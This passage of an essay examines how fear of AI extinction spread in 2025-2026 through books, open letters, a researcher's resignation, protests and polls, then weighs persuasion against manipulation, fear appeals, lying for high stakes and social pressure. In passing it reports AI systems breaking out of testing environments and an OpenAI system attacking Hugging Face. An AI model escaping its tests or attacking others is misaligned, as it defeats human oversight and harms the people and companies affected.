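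*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. A book mostly spreads an idea by broadcast, since thousands of readers can get it directly from the book rather than from one another. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, among them Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Signing takes a minute, so Centola's theory predicts that it will spread easily through single contacts, and celebrities can reach people who would never read a paper on alignment. The number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people would do anything harder.

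The Pro-Human declaration followed in March 2026, with a broader appeal for AI that stays under human control. The order of the book, the statement and the declaration is consistent with each having caused the next, but nobody has shown that the book's readers were the people who signed, or that the later documents would have failed without the earlier ones.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Some employees were probably willing to sign only once enough others had, because an employee who complains alone may damage her career, but managers can't easily punish 1,100 people. To confirm this, researchers would need to know the order in which people signed and whether later signers had been waiting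 for earlier ones.

The largest surge in attention began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people by the next day. The main post had 159 million views when Newton (2026) wrote *The AI safety vibe shift*, and the reply in which Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% had 41 million.

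The warning wasn't new. Another safety researcher had left Anthropic in February and caused only a minor stir, and Newton admits that Coxon's post didn't make much of an impression on him at first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out one difference, that important staff still at the company publicly agreed this time. That fits both Kuran's and Granovetter's accounts, since each person who speaks makes it safer for the next. But Hubinger is a poor example of someone revealing a hidden opinion. Although his audience grew, he had been posting such warnings for years, and had said in a 2022 talk that a model which thought it could kill people might simply do so.

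Kuran's account fits some of Coxon's other colleagues better. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some were quietly making plans and had looked at property in the countryside. Kuran's account may also fit the members of Congress who praised Soares's book only in private. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) similarly describes worries that had been building and then broke out in offices and around dinner tables.

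Coxon's wording may also have helped his post spread. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just published a blog post on similar themes in what Newton calls "less lacerating terms", and it caused far less excitement. Coxon accused named companies of gambling with people's lives, the kind of moral and emotional language Brady studied. But Coxon had also quit his job, and Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* how much he had sacrificed to do so. The two posts differed in so many ways that nobody can say what the wording contributed.

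Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, notes that Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance too and asked them to spread the word, which would be normal practice. He doesn't think it was a large political campaign, because nobody involved seems to have expected such a response. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried out by September because AI had become visibly more powerful and an OpenAI system had attacked the company Hugging Face.

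If Lambert is right, much of what looks like contagion may have been people reacting independently to the same events. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) contains a small piece of evidence for this. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Clark can't have been responding to Coxon's post, which came later, but both could have been responding to the same events that summer.

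Company leaders joined in within days. On September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should deliberately pace the growth of AI's abilities. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each endorsed it, though a company gives up much less by endorsing an essay than by delaying a product. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says these calls drew even more attention to the risk. The calls are also the clearest case of a threshold in the sequence, because Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for another to move.

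The street protests have been far smaller than the online audience. Campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in mid-September, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) links their protest directly to Hubinger's figure. Irreplaceable held a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses on October 20, but only about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026).

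McAdam's findings are the most useful for understanding the walkout. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and people from national labour unions founded Irreplaceable, which lists 18 partner organisations, including the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and National Nurses United. A nurse who already knows her union's organisers can hear about the walkout from several people she trusts. This explains how the organisers recruited but doesn't establish why anyone came. Irreplaceable could find out as McAdam did, by comparing people who signed up and came with people who signed up and stayed at home.

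About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on February 28, 2026. PauseAI, which organised the march with the group Pull the Plug, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. On November 21, PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Jordan Mills, 2026). This more than threefold growth in nine months would fit either marchers bringing their friends or the September news persuading people one at a time.

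Two weeks later, on December 5, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people through central London behind giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, gives a similar estimate of the crowd. This march had different aims, so its turnout doesn't show that the movement shrank in a fortnight. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* mentions misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environmental damage from data centres, but not extinction. Some marchers may fear extinction as well, but it would be wrong to assume they all do.

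### What people tell pollsters

Far more people say they are worried than have marched. Poll results vary widely, partly because pollsters ask different questions. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed registered voters in early summer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) report polls of American adults taken after the September resignation. SmarterArticles summarises two other polls.

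| Date | Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| May 29 to June 3, 2026 | The Argument | Will humanity go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| September 13 to 15, 2026 | Public First for Politico | How big is the risk that AI will someday destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
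| September 30, 2026 (published) | Quinnipiac University | Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned, including 38% "very concerned" |
| October 8, 2026 (published) | AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes |

The polls in the table asked different questions, so they don't show that fear more than doubled between June and September. A person who sees a "moderate" risk may not think extinction is likely. Ruth, for example, would have to answer no to The Argument's question and yes to Quinnipiac's. SmarterArticles attributes the change to the September news, which is plausible, but showing it would require asking the same question before and after the news.

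American liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity, while conservatives' views have hardly changed. According to YouGov, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives newer figures of 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

Worry about survival can also be about people misusing AI rather than about superintelligence. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. People who worry may also prefer a slowdown to a ban. While 47% preferred slowing down, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not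 stop it.

The Argument's poll gives the best measure of the gap between worry and action, or at least priorities. Although 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 13 of those who expect extinction. About 4% of voters put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, or about one in 18 of those who don't expect it. These shares are approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people only slightly more likely to treat it as a leading political issue.

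SmarterArticles argues that if people really held this belief, there would be boycotts, voters who cared about little else, and petitions with tens of millions of signatures. It also notes that a March 2026 Gallup poll asked about 16 national worries and AI wasn't one of them. The poll is weak evidence, because Gallup chose the list and respondents couldn't add to it. The larger argument has some force, since people can easily tell a pollster "somewhat likely" without having thought about the answer. But people may, like Ruth, sincerely believe in the danger and not act because they doubt they can affect it.

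The gap may also exist because people are waiting for others, as in Granovetter's square, or don't know anyone who is going. Lakshya Jain, who runs political data at The Argument, thinks voters will regard AI as a theoretical danger until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion in the United States. Polls had found that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

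If he is right, the gap could close quickly after a disaster. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain represent about 46 million people. Only one in 460 of them would need to march for MIRI to have its 100,000 marchers. But people have agreed with many causes for decades without marching for them, and the threshold model can't predict whether they will march for this one.

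### Why the number of believers proves little

When Ruth reads that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk, she may feel that they have checked her conclusion and found it sound. They have done so only to the extent that they reached their views separately. In a 1992 paper on fads and customs, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that copying can quickly make agreement useless as evidence, even when everyone is sensible.

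Suppose people decide one after another whether a warning is true. Each has read something that points to the right answer 60% of the time, and each can see what the earlier people decided, but not what they read. If the first two both decide the warning is true, the third should agree even if her own reading points the other way, because their decisions together outweigh it. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her decision and should also agree, as should everyone after. If people toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced, a long line will end up agreeing on the wrong answer about 37% of the time, compared with 40% for the first person alone. A thousand people who copy one another are barely more reliable than one, whereas the majority of a thousand who judged separately would almost never be wrong.

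The September news was partly like this. Hubinger's 10% appeared in newspapers, on protesters' signs and on Irreplaceable's website, and Ruth might easily see it 20 times in a week. It would still be one man's estimate, and he had held similar views since at least 2022. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere, but people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. The incidents in which AI systems broke out of their testing environments are better evidence about the danger than the number of people who shared his post.

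As Dawkins's comparison with viruses suggests, a belief also spreads further if it gives people a reason to pass it on. Two groups might both think there is a 10% chance of extinction. If the first thinks public pressure can prevent it and the second thinks nothing can be done, the first will write articles, hold meetings and knock on doors, while the second will say nothing. Ruth will hear almost entirely from the first group, even if the second is larger and has better arguments. Her duty to join a campaign depends heavily on whether campaigning works, and the people who talk to her about AI are an especially poor guide to that.

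None of this counts against the belief itself. Some people who worry about AI have examined the evidence themselves, and their agreement deserves more weight than that of people who only saw a headline.

Disbelief spreads in the same ways. Trump said in September that he had no concerns about extinction and soon afterwards called such fears a hoax, which gave his supporters a view they could adopt without reading about the subject. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public and that it is time to challenge it. Whether or not he is right, people who think companies are using fear as marketing will want to warn others not to fall for it. In an office where people laugh at talk of superintelligence, those who worry may keep quiet, so to each of them everyone else seems confidently sceptical.

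Copying may explain the flat line among conservatives in YouGov's figures as much as it explains the steep one among liberals. Both groups had access to the same news about AI, so the difference between them probably reflects whom they listen to more than how dangerous AI is. For most of the past 20 years, very few people believed that AI might end humanity, and that was no better evidence of safety than the recent polls are of danger. Ruth and Maya would each learn more from an engineer who could explain why a safety test failed, or why the failure was harmless, than from a thousand marchers or a pharmacy full of people laughing.

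## When persuasion becomes manipulation

A campaigner who wants Ruth's colleagues to join a march could show them the evidence about AI. She could also frighten them with a film, quote an alarming number without its source, or hide what she is asking them to sign. Philosophers define manipulation differently, so they disagree about which of these methods would be manipulative.

### Bypassing, trickery and hidden influence

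On one leading account, manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink, if such messages worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this idea is hard to turn into a definition. If "bypassing" means leaving out reasoning altogether, hardly any real influence counts as manipulation, and even a guilt trip doesn't. If it covers every influence that isn't purely rational, dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation.

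Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. A manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much concern for something that hardly matters to her choice. Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous of a faithful wife. For Noggle, what counts is whether the manipulator himself regards the result as a mistake. Others, such as Jason Hanna, think it must actually be a mistake. If someone like Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, terrifies an audience and turns out to be wrong, he may have manipulated them by Hanna's standard. He hasn't by Noggle's, because he thought their terror fitted the facts.

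Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their examples include advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and the use of personality profiles to influence voters. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions, and that the deepest harm is to people's control over their own choices. But nagging and guilt trips also seem manipulative, even though they are easy to notice, so manipulation isn't always hidden.

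### Four messages about AI

The table applies the three accounts to four messages that Ruth might come across.

| Message | Bypasses reasoning? | Tricks people into a mistake? | Hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vivid story about extinction | Partly, because it works through fear | If it causes more fear than the teller thinks the evidence supports | Rarely |
| A probability without its source | No, though nobody can check it | If the speaker knows people will trust it too much | If she leaves out the source on purpose |
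| A petition that looks like a poll | Yes, if people sign without realising it | Yes, if they think they are only giving an opinion | Yes, unless the page explains |
| A campaign that leads with jobs or child safety | No, if the threat is real | If the organisers think the argument is weak | If they hide their main aim |

Suppose a campaign film follows a girl through the last day of her life, after an AI releases a virus. The film contains no evidence that this will happen, but it can help people grasp what a number means. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may also tell smokers nothing new, and few people call that manipulative. However, every detail in the film makes the story easier to imagine and less likely to come true exactly as told. A viewer who leaves thinking "this is what will happen" has acquired a false belief, which the filmmaker could prevent by stating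 on screen how likely she thinks extinction is.

Personal stories may have a stronger effect. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people write stories about how a distant policy might affect them. In one experiment, participants used it to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the US government had cut training grants. Others read a standard story about a girl cured of cancer or used the tool to write about something unrelated. The paper reports that personalised stories make distant policy risks feel close. A campaign could do the same with extinction, using Anna's street and the names of her children. Anna would know she was reading a story, but she might not notice how much of her fear came from the familiar names.

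The number on a placard that reads "10% chance AI kills everyone" might come from Hubinger, a survey or Ruth. A passer-by could easily take it for a measurement, like a forecast of rain. Adding "according to one Anthropic researcher" would solve most of the problem. A marcher who doesn't know where the number came from isn't trying to trick anybody, so Noggle's account doesn't cover her, but Michael Klenk's does, because he thinks people manipulate when they don't care whether their methods give others real reasons.

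Even a number with a source can mislead. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Ruth's estimate likewise sounds worse as a 10% chance of extinction than as a 90% chance of survival. Some people defend this kind of framing because a speaker has to choose one version or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but Jones still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Ruth can avoid most of the difficulty by giving both numbers.

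In September 2026, Irreplaceable published a page called "Does This AI Researcher's Warning Worry You?", a petition presented as a poll. People who answer a poll report an opinion, but people who sign a petition make a demand and lend their names to a campaign. If visitors learn that they have signed a petition only after they click, they never had the chance to consider whether to sign, and the page is manipulative on all three accounts. It isn't manipulative on any of them if visitors are told before they click. The format could also mislead people who see the results, because worried people are the most likely to respond. A politician could infer almost nothing about public opinion from the fact that 95% of visitors answered yes.

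A campaign that leads with jobs or child safety is harder to judge. The political theorist Keith Dowding would rule out appeals to reasons that the speaker doesn't accept herself. An organiser who cares most about extinction but also worries about layoffs passes this test, but she could still mislead people about what they are joining. If a warehouse worker signs up to protect his job and she tells a senator that he wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, she has used his name for something he never agreed to.

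Alan Strudler thinks a person is manipulated if a chain of events changes their behaviour only because they are unaware of it. The organiser can therefore ask herself whether the worker would leave if he read her private emails. A parent who joined to get a law protecting children from chatbots might not care that the organiser has larger worries, as long as she really is working for that law. Irreplaceable is open about its concern with existential risk, so its supporters can find out before they join.

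### What fear does to an audience

In psychology, a "fear appeal" is a message that tries to frighten people by describing the harm they will suffer if they don't follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Compared with milder messages or none, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the frightening message ended up more in line with the advice than about 61% of the comparison group.

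Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when the message also assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also found no benefit from making a moderately frightening message more frightening, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison. Campaigners therefore have little evidence that terrifying people works better than moderately frightening them.

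Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons and nearly 20,000 people to separate the effect of telling people that an action works from the effect of telling them that they can do it. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they said the recommended action worked, and 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it did. Telling people they were capable of the action made no detectable difference. If the same is true of AI campaigns, telling people that calls change legislators' votes should persuade them more than telling them that a call takes three minutes.

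But about 80% of these messages were about health, where people can usually protect themselves, for example by getting a tetanus vaccine. People frightened of superintelligence need governments to act. The average effect was only 0.06 across the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, which are closer to the case of AI. There is also less evidence about what people do than about what they say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, includes only one study that measured behaviour, and in that study adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

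These results suggest that campaigners will be more tempted to exaggerate how much a letter achieves than how likely extinction is. By Noggle's standard, ControlAI's staff aren't tricking anyone if they believe that each message to a politician makes "a massive difference". A campaigner who expects one letter to achieve almost nothing would be manipulating people if she wrote the same words, even if everything she said about the danger was accurate. She could honestly say that the letter has a tiny chance of contributing to an enormous result.

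### Experiments with warnings about AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether reading about AI changes people's views of it. One group of 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence was too weak to show whether their views had changed on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to extinction.

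The other 718 participants read neutral articles, some of which described AI systems as though they think and make decisions. This wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than its style, which is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about manipulation. But one of the frightening excerpts also described a ticking clock and looming risks, so it is unclear how much of the change came from argument rather than alarm. The researchers measured the change among those who read the frightening excerpts by comparing each reader's answers before and after, and some readers may have guessed which answers were expected.

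For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and the physicist Greg Kestin surveyed the audience before and after their own Harvard event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised objections for another 35, and then the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

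People also became more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people were genuinely updating their beliefs, but a skilful manipulator would leave an audience more confident too. More reassuringly, people heard objections before they answered again. Newcomers could have changed their estimates because the arguments were good, because the speaker was impressive, or because they wanted to give the expected answer. To find out which, researchers could have an equally impressive sceptic address a similar audience and survey both audiences again a month later.

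### The charge of fearmongering

Some critics think warnings about extinction are a sales technique, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth investing in. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* accuses Altman of "AI panic marketing", citing his remark that the worst outcome would be "lights out for all of us". Altman also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Activists don't sell AI, but they can gain donations, readers and attention from fear.

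Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes the journalist Alex Reisner, who complains that imagined problems dominate public conversations about AI while many developers are thinking about tangible ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this worry in three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw headlines about catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. They were much more concerned about the immediate risks than about extinction, and the catastrophic headlines didn't distract them from present harms. However, reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, and the experiments didn't test what legislators spend their time on.

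In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. They argue that executives' motives aren't evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Researchers with nothing to sell, they point out, were giving the same warnings years before the AI companies existed, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. They add that companies often play down the danger. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but when he addressed Congress in 2023 he talked about privacy, disinformation and jobs.

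A selfish warning can be true, but the speaker's motives still affect how much it is worth as evidence. If Altman would have talked about extinction whether or not he believed in it, listeners should ignore what he said, but they shouldn't treat it as a sign that AI is safe. The theory that his warnings were marketing also doesn't fit his record very well, since a salesman who relied on fear had every reason to use it in front of Congress.

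Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have long been reluctant to sound alarmist and that someone has to say what is happening. On Noggle's account, frightening people is not manipulative if the fear fits the situation. A doctor should tell a patient that her lump has a 10% chance of being cancer, even though this will frighten her. He would be manipulating her if he let her believe she was dying so that she would agree to an operation. Ruth can likewise try to make Anna afraid of a 10% risk of extinction, but not as afraid as she would be if extinction were certain.

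A critic who calls a campaigner a fearmonger could mean that he is wrong about the risk or that he is claiming more than he believes. Arguments about AI can show that he is wrong, but showing that he is insincere requires evidence of what he says in private. People who use the word often imply that a campaigner is insincere when they only have arguments that he is wrong.

People who dismiss the risk can manipulate in the same ways. An AI company might show a girl whom its products have cured of cancer so that viewers think about her and not about the risk. Claiming that "experts agree there is no danger" is at least as misleading as citing a 10% risk without a source. An industry group that campaigns against regulation in the name of small businesses, but cares mainly about the largest companies' profits, is hiding its aim, just as a campaign to prevent extinction can hide its aim by talking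 about jobs. Greenwood's satire about superintelligent dogs invites readers to laugh at the worry before they have examined it. But if Greenwood sincerely finds the worry that silly, the satire is no more manipulative than a horror film by someone who is sincerely afraid. Accusing someone of fearmongering can also be manipulative, if the accuser does it to make people think about who profits from a warning instead of whether the warning is true.

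### Whether the stakes excuse a lie

Suppose Ruth could win over a legislator by claiming to have seen a leaked memo in which a company's own scientists put the risk of extinction at 80%. There is no such memo. A treaty that cut the risk from 10% to 4% would save 480 million lives in expectation. If the lie raised the chance of such a treaty by even one in a million, it would save 480 lives in expectation. It may seem absurd to let 480 people die to avoid one lie.

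Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong, but few philosophers are so strict about manipulation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people think he is right to do it. On one common view, manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but saving enough innocent lives can outweigh the wrong. It would still be better to get the answer honestly if he could.

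Ruth's case differs from the interrogator's in ways that count against the lie. The terrorist is trying to kill people and has no right to keep her secret, while the legislator has done nothing wrong and it is her job to decide how to vote. Ruth would take that decision away from her by inventing the memo, and leave her to defend it to voters with a falsehood. The interrogator also has no honest way to find the bomb in time, whereas Ruth can alarm people with the truth. Many would be horrified to learn that companies are taking even a 5% risk with everyone's lives. A lie would be easier to defend if an engineer were about to start a system that Ruth had excellent reason to think would kill people, and only a false story would make him leave the room.

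A lie told to win support for a treaty can also make the treaty less likely, because people may find out. Suppose the lie raises the chance of a treaty by one in a million if nobody discovers it, and lowers it by 20 in a million if somebody does. The lie then does more harm than good once the chance of discovery is above about 5%. A legislator who asked to see the memo would quickly discover the lie. Discovery would also hurt other campaigners, including those who carefully gave their sources.

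The damage would be worse if lying became an accepted policy. Campaigners against extinction always think the stakes are enormous, so a rule that permitted lies whenever the stakes were high enough would always permit them. Once legislators knew about the rule, they would have no reason to trust anything the movement told them, including its best evidence. The few lies that worked would depend on other campaigners' reputation for honesty.

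Ruth's calculation also relies on her own estimate of the risk, which could be badly wrong. Suppose 20 people study the evidence, and the most reasonable estimate is 2%. Most of them reach a similar figure, but one concludes it is 60%. If high stakes excuse lying, that person has a far stronger case for it than the others, so lies would come disproportionately from the people who most overestimate the danger. Lying also makes their mistakes harder to correct. If Ruth gives the legislator her real reasons, an expert can check them for flaws, which isn't possible if she invents a memo instead. The treaty might also backfire, and her lie would then have helped cause the harm.

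People who want to build AI faster could reason the same way. An executive who is sure his next model will cure cancer might calculate that millions of people will die for each year of delay, and lie to a regulator about a failed safety test. He may be as sincere as Ruth, and as convinced by his calculation as she is by hers. If he is wrong about the model, he will have denied the regulator the evidence she needed to stop him.

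## Moral and social pressure

A campaigner who can't persuade someone may still be able to make refusing unpleasant. Suppose Ruth wants her colleague Ben to phone his representative about an AI bill. She could tell him that few politicians have heard the case for it and that a call takes three minutes, or she could pin a list to the staff-room wall with a tick beside the name of everyone who has called. The facts give Ben a reason to call because they bear on whether the call is worth making, whereas the list only makes it embarrassing not to call.

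A rough test for telling moral pressure from social pressure is whether the consideration would still matter if nobody could find out what Ben did. The politicians' ignorance would still matter, unlike the gap beside his name. The two kinds of pressure sometimes overlap, since Ben might take his colleagues' disapproval as a sign that he has missed something. It is a weak sign if they all got their opinion from Ruth.

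*You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal on the EA Forum, mostly gives reasons. It tells employees of AI companies that they would be supporting a goal their employer has already endorsed in principle. It also admits that someone might photograph them, that their employer might object, and that the California law on employees' political activity might not protect them. An employee who reads the appeal and stays at home loses nothing, but would lose something if the organisers published the names of everyone who stayed away.

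Pressure is sometimes justified. John Stuart Mill thought that other people may exact a duty from a person like a debt, through their opinion of him as well as through the law. If Ben owes the call, Ruth can fairly think less of him for not making it, and tell him so. It is harder to justify pressing him to donate. If he has some freedom to choose whom he helps, as Kant thought, a single refusal doesn't show that he has failed in his duty, because he may be paying for his mother's care.

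### What the neighbours will know

In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer measured how strong this kind of pressure can be. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, they sent one of four letters to each of about 80,000 randomly chosen households and nothing to about 100,000 others. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty.

| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
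| None | 29.7% |
| Appeal to civic duty only | 31.5% |
| Appeal, plus a notice that researchers were studying turnout | 32.2% |
| Appeal, plus the household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| Appeal, plus the voting records of the household and its neighbours | 37.8% |

People who received the last letter saw which of their neighbours had voted in two earlier elections and read that the senders planned to post everyone an updated chart after this one. In the United States, whether a person voted is public record, but how they voted is not. This letter raised turnout by about eight percentage points, more than phone calls usually do and about as much as a visit from a canvasser. The appeal to duty alone added less than two points, so most of the effect came from the prospect of exposure.

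The letter persuaded about eight in every 100 recipients to vote when they otherwise would not have. Another 30 would have voted anyway. The remaining 62 did not vote, even though they expected their neighbours to hear about it, and some of them may have been ill or unable to tell the candidates apart.

Letters like this make people angry. In January 2016, Ted Cruz's presidential campaign sent some Iowans a mailing headed "Voting Violation", which listed grades for them and for named neighbours. Iowa's secretary of state, a fellow Republican, complained that it misrepresented the law, because not voting isn't a violation. Cruz refused to apologise. He won the state's caucuses a few days later, but that doesn't show the mailing helped him.

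A campaign against superintelligence could probably get more phone calls in the same way. But the experiment provides no evidence that the letters convinced anyone that voting was a duty, and they might have worked just as well for a harmful cause. Voting is also an unusually easy case, because most Americans already think they should vote, and the letters threatened to reveal that they had failed by their own standards. Ruth's colleague Maya, who puts the risk at 0.1%, may think the AI bill is a mistake. If so, Ruth's list would push her to act against her own judgment or to say falsely that she had called.

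Pressure also affects what people give. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), DellaVigna, List and Malmendier sent fundraisers door to door and warned some households with a flyer. The warning reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When the flyer had a box people could tick to be left alone, donations fell by 28% to 42%, and most of the missing gifts were under $10. They estimated that refusing a fundraiser for a local charity felt about as bad as losing $3.80, and that the visits on average left households worse off. An AI campaign that let people opt out would therefore raise less, but much of what it lost would be money people gave only because they disliked saying no.

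Gentler methods also work. *Thank You for Voting* (Panagopoulos 2011) found that thanking people for having voted in the past raised turnout by two or three percentage points. People who receive a thank-you letter still learn that someone has looked at their voting record, but no one threatens to show it to their neighbours.

### Making AI work shameful

Soares asked people to be blunt about the danger. A commenter on his essay proposed being just as blunt about the people who cause it. The commenter wanted campaigners to shun the leaders, employees, investors and lobbyists of AI companies, and anyone who defends them on social media, and to call them all evil. Campaigners could forgive those who then exposed their employers or joined the campaign. He argued that parents naturally denounce anyone who threatens their children, so the public won't believe a movement that stays on friendly terms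 with AI researchers. He also thought a decade of polite discussion between safety experts and developers had failed.

The point about belief has the same weakness as the claim that anyone who really believed in the danger would act. Someone can believe in a danger and still reject a particular way of responding to it. For example, a nurse may be sure that a surgeon is about to make a fatal mistake and still think that calling him evil is a poor way to stop him.

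Several people objected. One thought that campaigners should call the work evil, but not most of the people who do it, because calling them evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Another worried about being wrong, since someone who has helped make a person an outcast can't undo it by saying "oops". A man who works on making Anthropic's models more capable replied that most people at AI companies have ordinary morals and don't expect their work to do such harm. He thought his own work reduced the risk, but gave a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. Others answered that clever people who have heard the warnings are responsible for what they do even if they didn't foresee the results, which seems right, though it would make them negligent rather than malicious.

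An OpenAI alignment researcher wrote that such talk, which by then included a comparison with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, made him less willing to engage with people who talked this way. He is one person, and he has an interest in not being shunned. But stigma may well affect conscientious employees most. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Schneider, Brun and Weber found that jobs people regard as immoral pay more, and that the people least troubled by acting immorally are the most willing to take them.

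Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 worry about extinction. If stigma leads 30 of the worried employees and 45 of the others to quit, the company shrinks to 925 people and the worried share falls from 10% to under 8%. The company would work slightly more slowly and less carefully. Campaigners should welcome this if they think the worried employees achieve nothing, but not if they think those employees have stopped dangerous releases. The company could also offer higher salaries to replace everyone who left.

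The philosophers Paul Billingham and Tom Parr think public shaming can be justified, because it helps uphold valuable social norms, but often isn't. In *Enforcing Social Norms* (2020) and a companion paper on online shaming, they argue that the norm has to be worth enforcing and that the shaming has to be necessary, proportionate to the wrong, respectful of privacy and free of abuse. It should also leave the person a way back into the community.

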